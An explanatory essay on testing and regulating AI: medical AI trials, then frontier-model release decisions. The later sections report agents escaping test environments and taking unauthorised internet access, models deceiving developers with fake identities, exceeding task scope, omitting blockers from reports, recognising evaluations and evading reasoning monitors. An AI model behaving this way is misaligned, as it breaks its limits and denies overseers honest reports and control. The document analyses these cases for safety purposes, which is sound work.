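Aviation regulators want to know how engineers built a network and what they can prove about it, while medical regulators put more weight on how well a product works on patients. This follows the practice with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. As with Waymo's driving tests, researchers can count missed diagnoses without explaining a network's weights, but the count applies only to the kinds of patients, clinics and staff in the study.

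### An eye test with targets set in advance

Diabetes can damage the retina, and more than 24,000 Americans lose some of their sight this way each year. Doctors can treat the damage if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR brings the examination to the clinics where these patients already see a doctor. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and neural networks look for signs such as small haemorrhages. The software then reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs a specialist, without a doctor checking the photographs.

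In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care clinics. The manufacturer paid for the trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advised on its design and targets. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the manufacturer until the end. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs for the software after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without knowing the software's answers.

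These are the results for the 819 people with complete data:

| | Software reports disease | Software reports no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts find disease** | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| **Experts find no disease** | 65 | 556 | 621 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. After statistical adjustments, the official figures were 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%.

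The targets were less strict than they sound, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. Even so, in earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had an average sensitivity of 33% to 73%. IDx-DR also detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

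The software couldn't give an answer for another 33 people because their photographs weren't good enough, and ten of them had the disease. The test is safe only if somebody follows up such patients. If a clinic sent them home without a referral, the test would in effect detect 173 of 208 people with the disease, or 83%.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the novice photographers, expert images that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and the wider range of patients. Based on the laboratory result, the test would have been expected to miss 3 in 100 patients with the disease instead of 13.

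FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first diagnostic AI that works without a doctor's interpretation. The trial measured the system's accuracy but did not measure whether it prevented blindness, which also depends on patients getting treatment after a correct result. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, tested an earlier step, whether young people with diabetes complete their eye screening. Autonomous AI raised the share who did to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The manufacturer says more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR. It also accepts legal liability for the results, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

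### The same test in a healthier population

Sensitivity and specificity don't tell a clinic how many of its alarms will be false. That also depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. The share of alarms that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, is:

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose three clinics each test 1,000 people with IDx-DR, and its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the trial:

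| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 209 | 71 | 25% |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 49% |
| 2% | 17 | 91 | 84% |

The software is equally accurate in all three clinics, but in the third, five out of six referrals are unnecessary. The trial's prevalence of 24% was unusually high because the team recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. Prevalence among the other 500 participants was 19%.

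A false alarm from an eye test sends the patient to a specialist, who will find nothing serious. In a hospital ward, nurses who get mostly false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

### A sepsis alarm that hospitals adopted first

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

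Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the Epic Sepsis Model against 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figures. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms.

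Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, a definition the researchers thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The measured accuracy depends on who decides what counts as a case, a problem that also arises in defining a pedestrian for a car's emergency brake.

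The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order may be accurate but give the doctor no new information.

Michigan's result doesn't apply everywhere either. Outside researchers have measured AUCs for this model from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's figure, good or bad.

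Epic released a second version in 2022, which each customer can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

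| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems. The last two columns also show the effect of prevalence. A patient without sepsis was three times as likely to be flagged in Oregon as at MetroHealth. But a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

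The 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores for them are unreliable. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. If those count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

The results may also be slightly circular. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to order them. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. They didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

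By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, even though a bad result for it had been published.

### MASAI: randomising the whole screening process

Randomised trials can show what happens to patients when doctors use the software, which accuracy studies do not. One of the largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the system rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked for them.

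The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These reveal cancers that both the software and the radiologists may have missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
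|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided beforehand that AI support would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support passed fairly narrowly. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could explain a difference of 11 cases. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces a *Lancet* press release, presents the 12% as a real reduction. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls it non-significant.

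The stronger results are a 29% increase in cancers detected and a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. But AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Chance may explain some of the gap. The other extra cancers may be ones that standard screening would have found later, in which case finding them early is a real benefit. Or they may include cancers so slow-growing that they would never have harmed the woman, who was then treated unnecessarily. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

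The trial also used a single AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England is starting a larger trial called EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. It will take three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

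MASAI is strong evidence because it tested the software and the radiologists together. Testing a model alone can give the wrong idea of how much it will help. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4, an older language model, scored 92% on written diagnostic cases on its own. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%.

### Running a model in silence

A hospital can find some problems much more cheaply with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but the staff treating them don't see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to the patients. Lavin and colleagues require something similar at level 8 of their readiness scale.

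*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from the original dataset, it had an AUC of 0.90. In the silent trial, which began in August 2020, the AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

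The team considered three possible causes: the new patients were younger, more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Adding age and side to the model hardly helped. The team then noticed that the training images were JPEG files, whereas many of the new ones were PNG files. JPEG compression slightly changes an image, in ways a person would rarely notice. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After the team retrained the model on the combined data, the AUC reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

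A hazard analysis of kidney surgery would probably not have listed the file format. The silent trial revealed the problem without anyone having to anticipate it, and without affecting any children. Doctors would probably have noticed this fault anyway, because the model flagged everybody, but they could easily have overlooked one that affected only the images from a single machine.

Silent trials are usually short. Those for models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted 4.4 months on average, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists on how to run or report a silent trial.

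A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the output. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies later found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. Because the study only compared results before and after, something else may have caused the drop. But if AI did weaken the doctors' skills, a silent trial would have missed it, because nobody would have been relying on the software.

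### Approving an update before it exists

A trial's results apply to the version that researchers tested. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same after approval, and that significant changes generally require a new application. This requirement slows corrections to a network that its maker could retrain in a week.

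The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan doesn't allow a device to keep learning by itself or take on a new medical use, and doesn't let the manufacturer swap in any model it chooses.

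*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that followed such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The final test could not include patients whose data the manufacturer had used for retraining. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do about as well as the previous version in each subgroup of patients.

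Without the subgroup check, a gain among common patients could hide a loss among rare ones, as SMIRK's average hid its failures with the construction worker. Fixed targets prevent small losses from adding up, as they could if the manufacturer compared each version only with the last. Five updates that each lose two percentage points would turn a sensitivity of 90% into 80%.

A plan can still fail if the manufacturer tests too many candidates. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If retraining produces 20 inadequate versions and the manufacturer tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test patients.

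Larger changes may need another trial. IDx-DR's manufacturer ran a new study at eight clinics when it developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast photograph of each eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study.

Few companies have used the plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and don't know the reason. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a manufacturer defines in advance, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

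### How much evidence to require

Randomised trials like MASAI are rare. A 2025 study summarised by the software company IntuitionLabs found that fewer than 2% of the AI devices FDA had cleared were backed by randomised trials. FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service brief quoted by IntuitionLabs, so at that rate fewer than 30 would have such a trial.

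Not every device needs a trial. If a program measures the volume of the heart on a scan, engineers can check it against careful manual measurements. The low number of trials is more worrying for software that influences a diagnosis or decides which patients a doctor sees first.

The main argument against requiring more evidence is that patients would wait longer for products that work. MASAI took almost five years from enrolling its first woman to reporting its final results, and a company may replace its software several times in that period. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that randomised trials are also expensive. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, surgeons warn that improvements would be delayed too if every update needed its own review. Waiting harms patients who would get no examination without the product, as is the case for many people with diabetes.

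Only about 5% of AI devices have had a report of harm or malfunction after going on sale. Supporters of lighter rules could also cite this figure, but it is weak evidence of safety because failures can go unnoticed. If a sepsis model gives no alert and the patient dies, staff may never learn that it should have given one, so nobody files a report. The Michigan researchers found the missed cases only because they went through the records of every patient.

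The delay also depends on the kind of trial. IDx-DR's trial took seven months to enrol its 900 patients, and FDA authorised the product nine months later. Requiring an accuracy trial on new patients would therefore delay diagnostic software much less than requiring proof that it reduces deaths. An accuracy trial would have revealed the gap between 97% and 87%, and a similar trial of Epic's first model could have exposed its problems before hundreds of hospitals bought it.

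Hospitals that already plan to introduce a product in stages can get stronger evidence with little extra delay by choosing at random which sites start first and comparing them with the sites still waiting. Researchers have used this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, to test AI in acute stroke care. A hospital group that needs a year to install a sepsis alarm on all its wards could do the same, and by the end it might know whether fewer patients die on wards with the alarm.

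## Release decisions for general-purpose AI models

A hospital can count the cases a sepsis alarm misses because the alarm has one job. But the language models behind ChatGPT and similar products can be used for many tasks, such as writing a wedding speech, correcting a spreadsheet or working overnight to rewrite a company's software. Their makers can't list all these tasks in advance, so nobody can define an operational design domain for them. Without one, engineers can't say which test cases are representative, and a readiness level has no definite meaning.

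AI companies have responded by first asking what harm a model could cause, or help somebody cause, and then whether their safeguards make that harm unlikely enough. STPA also starts by naming losses, and researchers have applied it to a text-to-image generator.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A higher level therefore calls for more precautions, unlike on NASA's scale, where it is a reason to go ahead.

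GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). It can find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also rated Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement.

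A model with one of these ratings can still be released if its safeguards are good enough, and the word "sufficiently" leaves as much room for judgement as Waymo's unpublished targets.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advises on model releases. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can approve a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections. The company's top leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An aircraft maker cannot do this, because the regulator sets the assurance level.

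In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also has a separate governance framework, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

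### Tests at each stage

Like the Atlas missiles, general-purpose AI models can do damage while their makers are still testing them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks on a computer) had escaped from test environments.

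A release decision therefore comes too late to be the only safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet and has teams of its own models try to break out. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. If the system that halts output becomes unavailable, the output of the most capable models stops anyway.

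OpenAI has already had to use these controls. In September its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, including when it has an opportunity to do something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, covers several kinds:

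| What OpenAI tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Obeying restrictions | The model respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions |
| Honesty with users | It doesn't mislead them about its code or a broken search tool |
| Conduct at work | It behaves properly in realistic workplaces and in simulations of employees' coding sessions |
| Conduct under evaluation | It doesn't behave well merely because of how somebody will grade or train it |
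| Ease of monitoring | Monitors can detect bad behaviour, even when the model tries to evade them |

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block the model before employees used it, according to OpenAI's *Safety Overview*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the release. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which carried the Wall Street Journal's report.

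Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond a request without checking back.

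These faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair one function in a program, and the agent also changes the password settings on a server. An honest report would let the user undo the change. If the agent reports only the repair, the user may not find out about the change until somebody is locked out or an unauthorized person gets in.

Jain's statement gave no scores or pass mark. The coverage also leaves unclear whether the advisory group, OpenAI's leadership or somebody else made the decision. OpenAI publishes system cards for models it releases, such as the related GPT-6.1 Terra, so outsiders know much less about a model that failed than about those that passed.

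On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published results from simulated software projects involving GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left GPT-6 Astra in use, so the decision depended on which model was worse. Jackson writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than its predecessors, which supports OpenAI's choice.

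OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

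Failing to mention a missing file is close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. GPT-6.2 Astra may have had that fault to a much smaller degree, and mixed results can justify a release, as they sometimes do at Waymo. But without a published pass mark or GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or OpenAI judged the results differently.

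OpenAI also added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Those instructions don't automatically protect a company that builds its own agent on the model, so the model can make more of these omissions in one product than in another.

### Who should make the decision

Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving the model but calls it negligent to rely on any private company for such decisions. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, a competitor. Even if OpenAI is careful, another company may not be. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

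OpenAI's decision to give up a launch just before its annual developer event shows that a bad test result can stop a release. This is some evidence against the most cynical view of company testing. But one such decision doesn't show how many faults the tests miss, or what the company would do if it were further behind its competitors.

Outside assessors could help answer this. The day before the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI would still decide which models to release. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. If the assessors can publish unwelcome findings, the public will be better informed than it is about the Dutch tests of Tesla's system.

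### Ceiling and floor

A model's ceiling is the best it can do, and its floor is what users can count on every time. To measure the floor, testers have to repeat each question and try close variants of it, because a single try may not show how far the floor is below the ceiling.

Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 easy questions correctly every time, and gets each of the other 15 right four times out of five. It will score about 97% on a single try, although it is unreliable on about one question in seven. Someone who tried each question once would usually see a correct answer and have no reason to try again.

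A release decision requires measuring both a model's ceiling (the most it can do) and its floor (the worst it does), because they matter for different risks. Assessors of dangerous capabilities need to find the ceiling because an attacker needs only one success. If a model produces a working attack in 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The floor matters more for ordinary users. If an agent exceeds its instructions once in 10,000 tasks and people give it a million tasks a day, it will do so about 100 times a day.

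*GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that OpenAI measured dangerous capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to find their upper limit. The company ran safety evaluations, such as those on mental health conversations, at the lowest setting, because most people use the model that way. Testing at the lowest setting makes sense for short conversations, but it may not reveal an agent's worst behaviour, which may appear only after hours of work at a high setting.

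### When the model recognises the test

Testing assumes that a system behaves the same in a test as in use. This is true of a steel spring and of a network that detects pedestrians, and engineers have rarely had to state it. Volkswagen deliberately violated the assumption by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, because a model that can read a company's emails can also detect signs that the company was invented for the test.

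This makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. If the model treats most cases as likely tests, assessors see little of how it behaves in situations it treats as real.

Suppose assessors run 1,000 tests, and the model suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. It exceeds its instructions in 1% of those 960 tests and in 20% of the other 40. The assessors will count about 18 violations, a rate of 1.8%. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, its violation rate there will be about 18%, ten times as high.

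The assessors could look at the 40 unsuspecting cases separately. But even if they found no violations, the true violation rate in such cases could still be about 7%, by the same formula used for a robotaxi's clean record. They could also misidentify those cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in the reasoning they read.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, an assessor should still worry when it misbehaves, but can't be equally reassured when it behaves well. GPT-6 Astra often appeared to be aware that AISI's software projects were simulations, so one could object that it attacked only because it didn't take them seriously. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, replied that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real".

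More realistic tests would help, and OpenAI's simulations of its employees' coding sessions are a step towards them. Companies can also monitor real work, which would eventually expose a model that behaves well only under test. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models. But monitoring finds a fault only after people are exposed to it, and a model may evade it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in an evaluation, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

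### Assessing one use at a time

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper calls for structured safety documents before any of OpenAI's most advanced training runs continues, and describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It says they probably cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

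Much of safety engineering doesn't require a fixed task. A company can isolate a dangerous system, make it stop when its monitor fails, investigate incidents and give assessors some independence from the people selling the product. Some of the recent failures were also fairly ordinary. The model that got internet access in September exploited a configuration error, the kind of weakness a hazard analysis of the test environment should look for.

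One objection to using safety cases for general-purpose models is that a safety case has to name a use. If a model's maker can't name one, the argument has no definite conclusion. A list of hazards also goes out of date when the next version of the model can do something new.

Supporters of these methods can reply that someone eventually uses the model for a particular task and can assess it for that task. Suppose the health service with the blood-sample drone wants an AI agent to read requests from clinics and propose a flight timetable. One hazard is an urgent sample waiting too long, and an unsafe control action is cancelling its flight to make room for routine ones. A short conventional program can reject any timetable that leaves an urgent request without a flight within an hour. The health service can also deny the agent access to email and the internet, and test it on thousands of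 past requests. The safety argument then rests largely on the checking program and the restricted access, which engineers know how to test.

This reply is convincing for the flight planner, and would be for many other products built on general-purpose models. It is less convincing for agents like Codex, which companies sell for open-ended work and which may need wide access to be useful. It also doesn't address deliberate misuse, because an attacker who wants help breaking into a hospital won't carry out a hazard analysis. Only the model's maker can limit that risk for everyone. When the maker updates a model, the behaviour of thousands of applications can change on the same day.

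The model's maker and the health service therefore each have to assess part of the risk and depend on each other for information, like the supplier and the carmaker in Sub-STPA. OpenAI doesn't know about the blood samples, and the health service can't see how OpenAI trained the model. If the health service reads only the ratings for cybersecurity and biological weapons, it won't learn that the model sometimes fails to mention a missing file. In the health service's system, that file could hold all of one clinic's requests. The checking program would then miss any of that clinic's urgent samples that had no flight, because it would never have received the requests.
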